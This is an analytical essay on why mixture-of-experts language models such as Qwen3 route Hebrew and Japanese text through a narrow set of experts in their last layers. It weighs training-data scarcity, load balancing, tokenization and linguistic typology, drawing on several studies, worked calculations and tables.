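Hebrew builds most of its words by fitting a root of consonants into a pattern. The root *k-t-v* gives *katav* ("he wrote"), *mikhtav* ("letter") and *ktovet* ("address"). Japanese, like English, lacks this root-and-pattern morphology, but the last layers still collapse into a narrow set of experts for Japanese. The morphology therefore isn't necessary for the collapse, and neither are Hebrew's unwritten vowels.

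Right-to-left writing is an unlikely explanation, because computers store Hebrew text in reading order and reverse it only for display. The model therefore receives the first letter of a word first, as it does in English.

The Japanese test shows that the collapse isn't peculiar to Hebrew. But it doesn't rule out the typology explanation, because different structures could have the same effect. Verbs in both languages have many more forms than English verbs. If the number of forms is what narrows the routing, the collapse has the same linguistic cause in both languages.

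Hebrew and Japanese share some features that English lacks, although Bar Joseph and colleagues describe Japanese as typologically distant from Hebrew "in every major dimension". Both mark certain direct objects with a separate word (*et* in Hebrew, *o* in Japanese), both often omit subject pronouns, and neither has an indefinite article. None of these features is an obvious cause of routing collapse, but they show that unrelated languages, meaning those with no known common ancestor, can still have structures in common.

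Researchers have no agreed threshold for when languages are different enough to count as typologically diverse. In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) reviewed natural language processing papers that claimed a typologically diverse selection of languages. They found no set criteria for the claim, and the selections varied widely in how diverse they were. They also found that a skewed selection can make a model's multilingual performance look better than it is.

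### What the two languages still have in common

Hebrew and Japanese both use non-Latin scripts, so a tokenizer built mostly from English text may split both into pieces that carry little meaning. Both languages are also very different from English, so the late layers have less to reuse. Either factor could narrow the routing even if the model had seen plenty of text in both languages.

Translation could also widen the gap between English and both Hebrew and Japanese. Most TED talks are in English, and FLORES-200 consists of English sentences and their translations, so the English text was largely original while the Hebrew and Japanese text was translated. Translations tend to have a narrower vocabulary and plainer sentences than original writing, and less varied text may need fewer experts. Translation can't be the whole cause, because further training shrank the collapse on the same kind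 of translated text.

The Hebrew and Japanese results also come from the same model, so anything unusual about Qwen3's router, tokenizer or training would affect both. The Hebrew collapse in Nemotron makes a fault specific to Qwen3 less likely, but Nemotron's training data is also mostly English.

### A worked example

Probabilities make it easier to see how much the Japanese result should change anyone's mind. Suppose that, after seeing only the Hebrew collapse, someone considers four possible causes and gives each a probability of 25%: something peculiar to Hebrew, the frequency of the language in the training data, tokenization, and distance from English. If the cause is peculiar to Hebrew, Japanese has perhaps a 0.1 chance of collapsing for some reason of its own. If it is any of the other three, the chance is about 0.9. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of each cause:

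$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{cause}) \times P(\text{cause})}{\text{sum of the same product over all four causes}}$$

| Cause | Before | Chance of a Japanese collapse | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peculiar to Hebrew | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4% |
| Frequency | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 32% |
| Tokenization | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 32% |
| Distance from English | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 32% |

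The products add up to 0.7, and dividing each by 0.7 gives the last column. The Hebrew-specific cause is nearly ruled out. Frequency, tokenization and distance from English have each gained seven percentage points, and frequency is no more likely relative to the other two than it was before. A larger sample of Japanese text wouldn't help distinguish these three causes, because they all predict the same result.

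The numbers are invented, and the 0.1 chance is the most debatable. If many kinds of complex structure can narrow the routing, Japanese might well collapse for a different linguistic reason than Hebrew. Raising that chance to 0.5 gives the Hebrew-specific cause a probability of 16% and each of the others 28%. The example also treats the causes as mutually exclusive, although scarcity and tokenization could easily act together.

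### How scarce are Hebrew and Japanese?

The argument depends on the two languages being about equally scarce in training. Alibaba hasn't published the language shares of Qwen3's training data, but *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates them from the output of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model in the family. The model generated 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each with no prompt, and an automatic classifier identified the language of each text. The share of texts in each language estimates its share of the training data, assuming that an unprompted model writes each language about as often as it appeared in that data.

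| Language | Sample of web pages (Common Crawl) | Qwen3 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.0% | 73.4% |
| Chinese | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Japanese | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| German | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Dutch | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| All languages outside the top ten, including Hebrew | 15.3% | 1.0% |

Takase and Honda list the ten most common languages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Dutch is last at 1.9%, so Hebrew, which is not in the table, must be below that. Japanese is therefore at least twice as common as Hebrew on the web, and the real ratio is probably much higher, since Japanese has more than ten times as many speakers.

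Hebrew and more than a hundred other languages, including Korean, Arabic and Vietnamese, together make up an estimated 1.0% of Qwen3's data. Hebrew would have to supply 40% of that share to match Japanese. Dutch, which is more common than Hebrew on the web, rounds to zero, at fewer than 50 of the 100,000 texts. If Hebrew is no more common than Dutch in Qwen3's data, Japanese is at least seven times as common as Hebrew. Of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, that would be roughly 144 billion in Japanese and fewer than 18 billion in Hebrew.

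These estimates are rough. For Llama 2, whose developers published their language shares, the estimated and true rankings had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match), but this doesn't test how accurate the size of each estimated share is. The method may also miss very rare languages, and the larger Qwen3 models could differ from the small one. Still, the estimates would have to be far off for Hebrew and Japanese to be equally common.

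The assumption holds only loosely. Hebrew and Japanese are both scarce in pre-training data compared with English and Chinese, which is the comparison Bar Joseph and colleagues make, but one is probably much scarcer than the other. If scarcity causes the collapse, the scarcer language should collapse further, so a close match between the two would count against the frequency explanation.

The expected size of the difference depends on how routing responds to data, which nobody has measured for these models. Takase and Honda found that scores on tests of Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computing power spent on Japanese text, so each doubling of computing power raised scores by roughly the same amount. If usage entropy in the last layers followed the same pattern, Japanese should be at least a quarter of the way from Hebrew to English. Nobody can check this without figures for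 the two drops. As expected, the Japanese comparison shows more shared experts than the Hebrew one, but these counts don't isolate the last layers.

There may also be a threshold. If a language needs, say, 2% of the training data before the router develops varied routes for it, then languages with 0.4% and 0.05% would both fall short and look much the same. Alternatively, Japanese may be harder to write, so its extra data only brings it level with Hebrew.

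Some of Takase and Honda's other results fit that last possibility. They gave Qwen3-32B, a dense model, school mathematics problems in eleven languages and had it reason in either the language of the problem or English. On Japanese problems, it scored 77.6% when reasoning in Japanese and 87.2% when reasoning in English. The problems were in Japanese both times, so understanding them evidently wasn't the main obstacle. The corresponding scores were 88.8% and 89.6% for Thai, and 84.0% and 82.8% for Telugu. Thai and Telugu are among the languages that share the remaining 1.0%, so they probably have less data than Japanese, yet the model lost little or nothing by reasoning in them. Japanese had the largest loss of the ten languages besides English. The test covers only mathematics, the model has no router, and a quirk in how the test marks Japanese answers could account for some of the gap, but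 the amount of data alone doesn't predict how well Qwen3 works in a language.

### The missing contrasts

A common language far from English and a rare language close to English would separate the explanations that Hebrew and Japanese leave tied. On Takase and Honda's estimates, Qwen3 was trained on suitable examples of both, and FLORES-200 includes translations into all of them:

| Language in Qwen3 | Estimated share | Prediction if scarcity is the cause | Prediction if distance from English is the cause |
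|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 22.8% | No collapse | Collapse |
| Dutch | Below 0.05% | Collapse | Little or no collapse |
| German | 0.3% | Collapse about as severe as in Japanese | Little or no collapse |

German is particularly useful because its estimated share is close to Japanese's, while its vocabulary, grammar and alphabet are close to those of English. Bar Joseph and colleagues do not report results for any of the three.

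Suppose the worked example is extended with a test of German, which has a 0.8 chance of collapsing if frequency is the cause, 0.2 if the cause is tokenization or distance from English, and 0.1 if it is something peculiar to Hebrew. A collapse would raise the probability that frequency is the cause from 32% to 66%, and no collapse would lower it to 11%. The Japanese test could not have moved that probability as far in either direction.

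### Two languages are a small sample

Bar Joseph and colleagues consider their several million measured routing decisions per language enough for statistical power. With that many observations, one can estimate precisely how Qwen3 routes Hebrew TED talks. But a claim about underrepresented languages in general has a sample size of two, because each language is one observation.

If only 22% of underrepresented languages collapsed, two picked at random would both collapse about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.048). At the usual 5% significance level, two collapses out of two therefore barely rule out the possibility that 78% of such languages are unaffected. The evidence is even weaker than this because the researchers formed their hypothesis after seeing the Hebrew result, which leaves Japanese as the only real test of it.

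Observations can also provide less evidence than their number suggests if they aren't independent. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Two societies may have the same custom because they face the same conditions, but they may also have inherited it from common ancestors or copied it from each other, in which case they shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations that the conditions produce the custom. One remedy is to choose cases with as little shared history as possible, a principle followed by the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies.

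Hebrew and Japanese are unrelated, so common ancestry is an unlikely explanation for a pattern they share. Within a language model, the main source of dependence is the model itself. Qwen3 processes both languages with the same weights, and the same tokenizer, router and load-balancing penalty shaped how it handles them. If a decision by Qwen3's developers narrowed the routing of every minor language, seeing the collapse in a hundred languages would still count as only one observation about Qwen3. Independent evidence has to come from other models as well as other languages. So far, the evidence covers Hebrew in Qwen3, Hebrew in Nemotron, and Japanese in Qwen3.

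Researchers in other fields have been wary of similar comparisons. According to *Macro Comparisons Without the Pitfalls*, the psychologist Donald Campbell, who co-wrote a standard guide to research design, regarded cross-cultural comparison as a "weak form of quasi-experimental design". A better sample helps. In *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and Schlichtkrull (2024) developed a systematic way to choose structurally varied languages and found evidence that the choice affects how far results generalise. But varied structure alone wouldn't show whether frequency or structure shapes a model's output, since every language in the sample could be rare in the pre-training data.

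### The best case for the inference

The inference is still reasonable. One cause for two similar collapses is simpler than two separate causes, and both languages are already known to be scarce in the training data. The Japanese test could also have counted against the frequency explanation. If the Japanese results had resembled the English ones, they would have been strong evidence against the claim that underrepresented languages collapse. However, the test could not separate the effect of frequency from the effects of tokenization or distance from English.

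When developers trained the models on more Hebrew or Japanese, the collapse shrank in all three combinations of model and language. This comparison is close to Mill's method of difference, because the language and architecture stay the same while the training changes. The fact that more text reduced the collapse in two very different languages is stronger evidence than the fact that both languages showed it initially.

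But even if more training text improves a model's Hebrew and Japanese, it doesn't follow that a lack of text caused the problem. More text would also be expected to help if the two languages were intrinsically harder to write than English and so needed more of it.

Suppose that a language collapses whenever the model has seen too few tokens of it, and that English needs 100 billion tokens while Japanese, because of its structure, needs 200 billion. Japanese would then collapse with its estimated 144 billion tokens in Qwen3 and recover after 100 billion more. This before-and-after comparison would look the same as the one in the study. Yet English would not collapse with 144 billion tokens, so the difference between the languages at equal data would be entirely structural.

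The size of the data gap gives some support to the frequency explanation. Qwen3 saw about 180 times as much English as Japanese, and it's hard to believe that Japanese needs 180 times as much text as English. Scarcity is therefore very likely part of the reason English fares so much better. Mill's method of difference allows for a partial cause, since it shows that a circumstance is either the cause or "an indispensable portion of its cause". Only a comparison at equal data could show whether English would collapse at the same level of scarcity.

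Besides the amount of text, the intervention also changed the subject matter, the load-balancing pressure and the order of training, with Hebrew or Japanese coming last. A control run that gave a base model equally long further training without extra Hebrew would show how much of the improvement came from those changes, but the researchers don't report one. The Japanese model that received only fine-tuning is a partial substitute. Its last layers barely changed, so not every kind of further training repairs the collapse.

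The estimates of Qwen3's data also make it unclear which kind of frequency the repair depends on. The base model's data included an estimated 144 billion tokens of Japanese, and the Swallow team's further training added a little under 100 billion tokens of Japanese web text. That less than doubled the total, not counting any other Japanese in the mixture, yet the further training removed most of the collapse. The base model already had at least seven times as much Japanese text as Hebrew, with no obvious benefit. If the repair depended on the total amount of text, the sevenfold difference should have had the larger effect.

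The language's *share* of the training text fits better. Both languages had a small share in the original training, and Japanese rose from about 0.4% to nearly half in the Swallow team's mixture. This would also be consistent with the load-balancing penalty playing a role, since the penalty is sensitive to a language's share.

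## Why would a rare language use fewer experts, and does it?

The load-balancing penalty may be one reason. Because it depends on total expert use across the training mixture, it puts much more pressure on a common language than on a rare one.

### What the penalty measures

In a layer with $N$ experts, the usual load-balancing loss, as given by Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, is

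$$\text{LBL} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of the router's selections that go to expert $i$ in a batch of training text, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. Developers multiply the result by a small weight, such as the 0.002 that Bar Joseph and colleagues chose, and add it to the model's prediction error. The formula uses both quantities because $f_i$ changes only in jumps, when an expert enters or leaves the top $K$, so it provides no useful gradient for training. $P_i$ changes smoothly, so training can lower the probabilities of experts with a high $f_i$.

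If the probabilities match the selections, the loss is 1 when all experts receive equal shares, and it rises as use becomes less even. For example, four experts with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a loss of $4 \times (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08$. In Qwen3, the highest value is 16, when every token goes to the same eight experts.

The effect on a rare language depends on how much text the penalty is calculated over. Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and most open-source training software calculates the penalty separately on each processor's portion, or micro-batch, before averaging. A micro-batch contains only a few passages, often of the same kind. If they were all in Hebrew, the penalty would push the router to spread that Hebrew evenly across the experts, however rare Hebrew was in the training data overall.

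Qiu and colleagues instead counted selections over the whole batch of 512 or 1,024 passages, so expert use had to be even only across the batch's mix of text. They trained models of up to 43 billion parameters with both methods. With micro-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts received over 20% of the mathematics tokens, and benchmark scores rose by about two points. Calculating the balance on a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, worked almost as well as global balancing, so the benefit came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens.

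The researchers compared subjects, but the same reasoning should apply to languages. A rare language can escape the penalty only if the calculation pools it with plenty of other text. Most of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, so Qwen3 probably uses the global version. Bar Joseph and colleagues don't state which version they used for their Hebrew training.

### The minimum for one language

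Bar Joseph and colleagues don't work out what balance implies for a single language, but a short calculation gives a minimum. Suppose a language supplies a share $p$ of the tokens, and balance over the mixture is perfect, so that every expert receives exactly $1/N$ of all selections. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of the language's own selections that go to expert $i$, and $r_i$ the same fraction for the rest of the mixture. Then

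$$p\,q_i + (1-p)\,r_i = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_i \le \frac{1}{pN}$$

because $r_i$ can't be negative. No expert can take more than $1/(pN)$ of the language's load. Usage entropy is the average of $\log_2(1/q_i)$ over the language's selections, and each of these values is at least $\log_2(pN)$. Therefore

$$H_{\text{usage}} \ge \log_2(pN)$$

The minimum effective number of experts is simply $pN$, so a language with 90% of the tokens needs an effective number of at least 90% of the experts. For any language with less than 6.25% of Qwen3's mixture (8/128), the 3-bit minimum that comes from using eight experts per token is higher and applies instead. The table applies the calculation to several mixtures, using Takase and Honda's estimates for Qwen3's original training data:

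| Language and mixture | Share | Minimum usage entropy | Minimum effective experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language that dominates its mixture | 90% | 6.85 bits | 115 |
| English in Qwen3's original training | 73.4% | 6.55 bits | 94 |
| Hebrew in the continual pre-training mixture | 60% | 6.26 bits | 77 |
| English in the continual pre-training mixture | 40% | 5.68 bits | 51 |
| Chinese in Qwen3's original training | 22.8% | 4.87 bits | 29 |
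| A rare language | 1% | 3 bits | 8 |

Load balancing forces a common language to use many experts but allows a rare one to use only a few. A language with 1% of the mixture could send every token to the same eight experts and fill only 16% of their quota, and other languages could fill the rest. Takase and Honda estimate that all the languages in Qwen3 other than English and Chinese add up to less than 4% of the data. Those languages could all use the same eight experts in a layer without breaking perfect balance.

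In practice, balance isn't perfect, and the balancing loss penalizes each departure from it. Suppose a language with share $p$ sends all its tokens to the same eight experts, while the rest of the text spreads evenly over all 128. The loss rises from 1 to $1 + 15p^2$. For Japanese, with an estimated 0.4% of Qwen3's data, the increase is 0.00024. For Hebrew at 60% of the mixture, it is 5.4, more than 20,000 times as much. The penalty therefore puts almost no pressure on the router to spread a rare language over more experts.

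This doesn't explain why a rare language would collapse, or why it would do so mainly in the last layers, since the penalty has the same form in every layer. Bar Joseph and colleagues propose that the router has too few Hebrew contexts to learn from, which could explain the collapse but is untested. The middle layers might avoid the problem because they route tokens largely by content, so Hebrew can use routes the model developed for English.

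### What happens at 60% Hebrew

The calculation also bears on the result after continual pre-training, when usage entropy for Hebrew overtook that for English in most layers. The minimum is higher for Hebrew (6.26 bits) than for English (5.68 bits), which fits this result, although English could still have had the higher entropy. But with only two languages in the mixture, any unevenness in one has to offset unevenness in the other. If an expert takes 1% of the English selections instead of an even 0.78%, it has to take 0.64% of the Hebrew ones. At a ratio of 60 to 40 between Hebrew and English, each expert's share of English selections must be 1.5 times as far from even as its share of Hebrew ones, so Hebrew will usually have the higher entropy.

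Hebrew overtook English in nearly every expert layer, even though English was still far more common across all of Nemotron's training. If the model's Hebrew training used the 99 billion tokens listed for Hebatron, and 60% of them were Hebrew, it added about 59 billion Hebrew tokens, or 0.2% of everything the model had processed.

The relevant frequency may therefore be a language's share of the *recent* training data. The weaker adaptation that Bar Joseph and colleagues saw with a penalty weight of zero also supports this. The late layers may also have learned more varied ways of writing Hebrew from the additional Hebrew text, but that alone wouldn't explain why Hebrew overtook English.

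Qwen3 fits less well, because its Hebrew entropy still dropped in the last layers after the extra training. Even with perfect balance, entropy could fall to 6.26 bits, 0.74 below the maximum, but no lower. Without a figure for the remaining drop, it's unclear whether Qwen3 stayed within that limit.

### Why English falls below its own minimum

The perfect-balance model clearly fails for English in the original Qwen3. Under that model, English should have a usage entropy of at least 6.55 bits, or 94 effective experts. In most layers it had only about 5.0 to 5.5 bits, or less than half as many effective experts.

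Part of the gap probably comes from the test text. The minimum applies to all the English in the training mixture, including textbooks, mathematics and discussions of code, whereas the test used only TED talks and FLORES-200 sentences. If experts specialise by subject, the test text will need only some of the experts that English uses overall.

Balance is also only approximate. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) compares models trained with a balancing loss to models balanced another way. As the researchers measured balance over larger batches, it kept improving with the other method but levelled off with the loss, so models trained with the loss remained somewhat uneven however much text was included. Bandarkar and colleagues found a more extreme case in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, whose first layer sends every language to the same few experts. They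 couldn't explain this, but suggested that the model might be very poorly balanced.

If the test text is the main reason for the gap, it is puzzling that English talks don't also collapse onto a few experts. They are a small part of the training mixture, so the penalty would permit it. The lack of collapse suggests that late routers sort text more by language than by subject, so English talks spread across experts in much the same way as other English.

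Bandarkar and colleagues provide some evidence that late routers mostly ignore the subject of a text. They compared medical and mathematical text with general text, all in English, and found that routing differed most in the middle layers, whereas routing between languages differs least there. But if this is right, English talks should come close to 6.55 bits in the last layers, and there is no sign that they do. The calculation can suggest which of two languages will spread more widely across experts, but its figures in bits aren't reliable predictions.

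### Comparing more languages

If collapse can happen when a language has a small share of the mixture, rare languages in general should use fewer experts than common ones. In October 2025, Bandarkar and colleagues published results for a wider range of languages than Bar Joseph and colleagues tested. They covered English and 12 other languages, including French, Chinese, Thai, Lithuanian, Odia and Bambara, but not Hebrew or Japanese. They tested Qwen3, Phi-3.5-MoE, OLMoE and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which have between 16 and 128 experts per layer.

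For each FLORES-200 sentence, they averaged the router's probabilities over the tokens and measured how far this average diverged from the English version's. Routing becomes more concentrated with depth in every language, so they adjusted the measure to make layers comparable. The divergence follows a U-shape across the layers, which fits the three-stage picture. However, GPT-OSS diverged more in the first layers than in the last, and in Phi-3.5-MoE the U-shape appeared only after the first two layers.

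In the middle layers, languages that a model understood better had routing closer to English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and reading-comprehension scores was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS. The correlation didn't hold in the first and last layers, where even languages the model understood well diverged from English. So a language whose routing differs from English in the last layers isn't necessarily rare.

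*Narrow* late routing is a better candidate, and the comparison of random token pairs gives some indication of it. For each pair from the same passage, the researchers divided the number of experts both tokens used by the number at least one used. If two tokens use eight experts each and share four, the result is 4/12, or 0.33.

This overlap was highest in the rarest languages and lower in high-resource languages, though mostly still above the level for English. The frequency explanation predicts this gradient, and the sample was varied enough to make the result informative. The rarest languages in the sample weren't simply those with the least familiar scripts, since Bambara, a West African language that the models barely understand, uses the Latin alphabet.

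Bandarkar and colleagues attribute the high overlap to the load-balancing loss. They argue that when training text is mostly English, the loss produces many experts specialised in English tokens, leaving fewer for other languages. The entropy minimum is much the same idea in numerical form. But they didn't train models with different losses or language mixtures, so their explanation fits the result but is untested. The way the tokenizer splits words might also make tokens from the same sentence more alike in some languages than in others.

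Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, measured spread more directly. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 900 reading-comprehension questions in each of ten languages and counted the experts that the router selected. They call their measure routing entropy, but it pools all of a language's tokens first, so it is usage entropy. They divided the languages into three groups:

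| Group | Languages | Usage entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | English, Chinese | Highest |
| High-resource | German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Korean, Arabic | Moderately high |
| Low-resource | Bengali, Swahili | Much lower |

Chinese provides one of the contrasts missing from the comparison of Hebrew and Japanese. Its entropy is high, as the frequency explanation predicts, whereas distance from English would make it low. German and Japanese are also in the same group, as expected from their similar estimated shares of Qwen3's data. Swahili has low entropy despite using the Latin alphabet, so narrow routing doesn't require an unfamiliar script.

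This is better evidence for the frequency explanation than the resemblance between Hebrew and Japanese, but it has limits. Chen and colleagues describe the groups across the whole network and say only generally that entropy falls towards the last layers. Two languages could have similar averages and still differ in the last few layers, where the collapse occurs. Japanese entropy, for example, is moderately high in this comparison but drops sharply in the last layers in Bar Joseph and colleagues' measurements. Chinese may also benefit from a tokenizer that Alibaba designed with Chinese in mind.

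OLMoE was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, overwhelmingly English. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) found that its usage entropy was markedly lower for other languages than for English, especially in the middle and later layers. Further training on a balanced mixture narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

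In the final layer of the original model, the 13 other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Dutch, had routing similar to one another but very different from English. Dutch is one of the closest relatives of English, yet its routing was more like Arabic's. Scarcity explains this better than distance from English does, and a balancing penalty would easily permit it, because the 13 languages together were a tiny part of the training data. However, Dutch shares only about 9% of its tokens with English, which could also have made their routing differ.

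### Which experts a language uses

Language relationships clearly affect which experts a language uses, as distinct from how many. Chen and colleagues compared 13 languages in Qwen3's final layer and found that those from the same family, or with similar scripts, tended to use the same experts. Russian was similar to Ukrainian, for example, and Japanese to Chinese. Japanese and Chinese are unrelated but share many characters, so script or vocabulary probably matters more than grammar for that pair. Frequency could therefore determine how many experts a language uses, while linguistic properties influence which ones.

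Chen and colleagues also looked for experts that mainly serve one language. For each language, they took the 15 experts it used most in each layer. They then added up how often all ten languages used each of these experts, and called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of the total. If all ten languages used an expert equally, each would account for 10%.

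The number of exclusive experts doesn't rise steadily with the amount of data, since the high-resource group had fewer than the low-resource group. Chen and colleagues say in the main text that the dominant languages had the most, but in an appendix they say the low-resource languages did. They conclude that languages such as French and German perform well by sharing experts with English and Chinese, whereas Bengali and Swahili depend on their own experts and so gain less from what the model has learned in other languages.

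But the choice of languages could produce much of this pattern. If German, French and Spanish use an expert equally, none of them can account for more than a third of its use, so it can't be exclusive to any of them. Bengali and Swahili have no equally close relatives among the ten languages. If the sample had included Assamese and Hindi, some of Bengali's exclusive experts would probably have counted as shared, even with the same model and training data. So the counts reflect which related languages were in the sample as well as how much data each language had.

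### Removing a language's late experts

Chen and colleagues also disabled exclusive experts to test what those experts do. For one language at a time, they set the router scores of its exclusive experts so low that the router always chose others. They did this separately in the first five layers, five middle layers and the last five. The main test was MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into many languages. They recorded how many answers were correct and how many were in the intended language, a measure they call language consistency.

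Disabling the late experts cut average consistency from 90.9% to 56.9%. Disabling the middle experts lowered it only to 90.6%, and disabling the early ones didn't lower it at all. Other languages were mostly unaffected, so this is good causal evidence that late exclusive experts help keep a model writing in a particular language.

Language-specific routing in the late layers is therefore useful, so a language whose late routing differs from that of English isn't necessarily using the wrong experts. When Chen and colleagues steered the last layers towards the experts that dominant languages use, average accuracy on another mathematics test fell from 80.8% to 79.7%, whereas steering the middle layers towards English experts raised it to 82.7%. Bandarkar and colleagues also found that steering improved performance only in the middle layers.

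The size of the effect varied enormously between languages. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language before and after the researchers disabled its late exclusive experts, for the mathematics problems and for a separate translation test:

| Language | Group | Mathematics answers | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Dominant | 98.8 → 98.8 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| Chinese | Dominant | 95.2 → 89.2 | 99.4 → 65.7 |
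| French | High-resource | 88.0 → 3.6 | 90.8 → 13.1 |
| German | High-resource | 86.0 → 12.4 | 95.7 → 21.3 |
| Japanese | High-resource | 74.8 → 50.8 | 99.6 → 73.7 |
| Spanish | High-resource | 95.6 → 90.4 | 93.6 → 85.6 |
| Bengali | Low-resource | 97.6 → 24.8 | 99.6 → 46.4 |
| Swahili | Low-resource | 90.8 → 85.6 | 99.1 → 82.1 |

A simple frequency account would predict the largest losses in the rarest languages, because they supposedly depend on the fewest experts. English and Bengali fit this prediction, but French, German and Swahili don't. Answers in French fell from 220 out of 250 to nine, while Swahili lost only 13 answers. Chinese has a large share of the training data but lost a third of its translations, a much larger drop than in Swahili.

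Correctness follows the amount of data more closely. With their late exclusive experts disabled, Bengali and Swahili fell from an average of 69.8% correct to 46.4%, while the averages for the other two groups fell by less than half a point. The model still wrote mostly in Swahili but solved far fewer problems. Disabling early experts cut the low-resource average to 30.2% and the other averages by no more than 3.2 points. So the model's ability in a rare language may depend heavily on a few experts, even when its choice of output language doesn't. This pattern is tentative because there are only two low-resource languages, and the tables give both 20.4% and 30.4% as Swahili's score after the late intervention.

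Disabling experts shows whether other experts can take over, but it doesn't measure how widely a language's tokens are spread across experts. A language could use a few experts that are easy to replace, or many experts, including a handful it can't do without. So the losses in consistency don't refute the claim that rare languages use fewer experts, but they do count against the broader claim that the amount of training data determines how a model produces each language.

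These results don't favour the typology explanation either. French and Spanish are closely related, use the same alphabet and are both common on the web, yet consistency on the mathematics problems fell by 84.4 points in French and 5.2 in Spanish. No difference in grammar or quantity of data seems large enough to explain that. The researchers may have disabled more experts for French than for Spanish, or the experts the router selects in their place may happen to include some that can write Spanish but not French. Disabling the same number of experts in each language would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Chen and colleagues disabled every expert that passed the 40% threshold, however many that was.

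## Could tokenization or script be the cause instead?

A router's only input is a vector that the model builds from tokens. The way a tokenizer splits a language's text could therefore affect how many experts the language uses, whatever its grammar. Script matters too, because a tokenizer built mostly from English text has thousands of tokens it can also use for Dutch or Swahili, but few it can use for Hebrew.

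### How a tokenizer splits a rare language

Most tokenizers are built with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. When the sample is mostly English, most merged pairs come from English words, and whole words such as "drinks" become single tokens. Few Hebrew pairs are common enough to be merged, so Hebrew words stay split into short pieces.

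UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, adds to the imbalance. It uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Hebrew letter and three for most Japanese characters. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that this puts scripts with multi-byte characters at a disadvantage when a tokenizer builds tokens by merging bytes. A Japanese character can take two merges to become a single token.

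The table compares one sentence in three languages. Its token counts assume a tokenizer that has whole words for English but only single characters for Hebrew and Japanese.

| | English | Hebrew | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The cat drinks milk. | החתול שותה חלב. | 猫は牛乳を飲む。 |
| Characters | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Bytes | 20 | 27 | 24 |
| Tokens | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Different tokens | 5 | 9 | 8 |

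The sentence takes three times as many tokens in Hebrew as in English, and several of the Hebrew tokens are repeats. If the vocabulary lacked even the single characters, the tokenizer would fall back on bytes, and the sentence would take 27 tokens in Hebrew and 24 in Japanese.

Real tokenizers have come close to this. *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* (2024) gives 5.81 tokens per Hebrew word for the tokenizer of Mistral 7B, an open model, or about one per letter. *Introducing DictaLM* (2023) reports 1.1 tokens per Hebrew character for GPT-3's tokenizer, but only about 1.3 per *word* for a tokenizer trained on Hebrew. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) also gives 1.3 tokens per word for English with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. So Hebrew can be as compact as English when a tokenizer is trained on enough Hebrew. It is unclear where Qwen3's tokenizer falls between these extremes, because Bar Joseph and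 colleagues announced tokenization statistics but didn't report them.

Storage also distorts comparisons of how much text a model has seen. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define a language's byte premium as the number of bytes it needs to express some content, divided by the number English needs for the same content:

$$\text{BP}_A = \frac{\text{bytes}_A}{\text{bytes}_{\text{English}}}$$

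For the sentence in the table, the premium is 27/20 = 1.35 for Hebrew and 24/20 = 1.2 for Japanese. Japanese uses more bytes per character but far fewer characters. Over large collections of translated text, the premium is 5.10 for Burmese and 4.34 for Georgian, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

Token counts have the same problem. At the three-to-one ratio in the example, 18 billion tokens of Hebrew would hold as much content as 6 billion of English. Hebrew could then be scarcer in Qwen3's training data than its share of tokens suggests. Such corrections may not matter for performance, though. When Arnett and colleagues adjusted data sizes for byte premium, the adjusted sizes predicted benchmark scores slightly better, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13).

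### From data share to vocabulary to routing

Tokenization need not compete with the frequency explanation, since it may be one of the ways frequency takes effect:

**share of the data → vocabulary → routing**

A rare language gets few tokens of its own, and those tokens determine the router's input. Comparing languages with equally good tokenization would remove this part of frequency's effect and make frequency look less important than it is.

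But script can change the vocabulary even when the share stays the same. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on a family of open mixture-of-experts models, counts the tokens in parallel TED talks using two tokenizers, one from Meta's LLaMA and the other from umT5, a multilingual model.

| Language | LLaMA: total tokens | LLaMA: different tokens | umT5: total tokens | umT5: different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
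| Hebrew | 242,446 | 239 | 86,891 | 4,074 |
| Arabic | 256,952 | 187 | 88,406 | 8,037 |
| Japanese | 144,825 | 931 | 63,491 | 6,860 |
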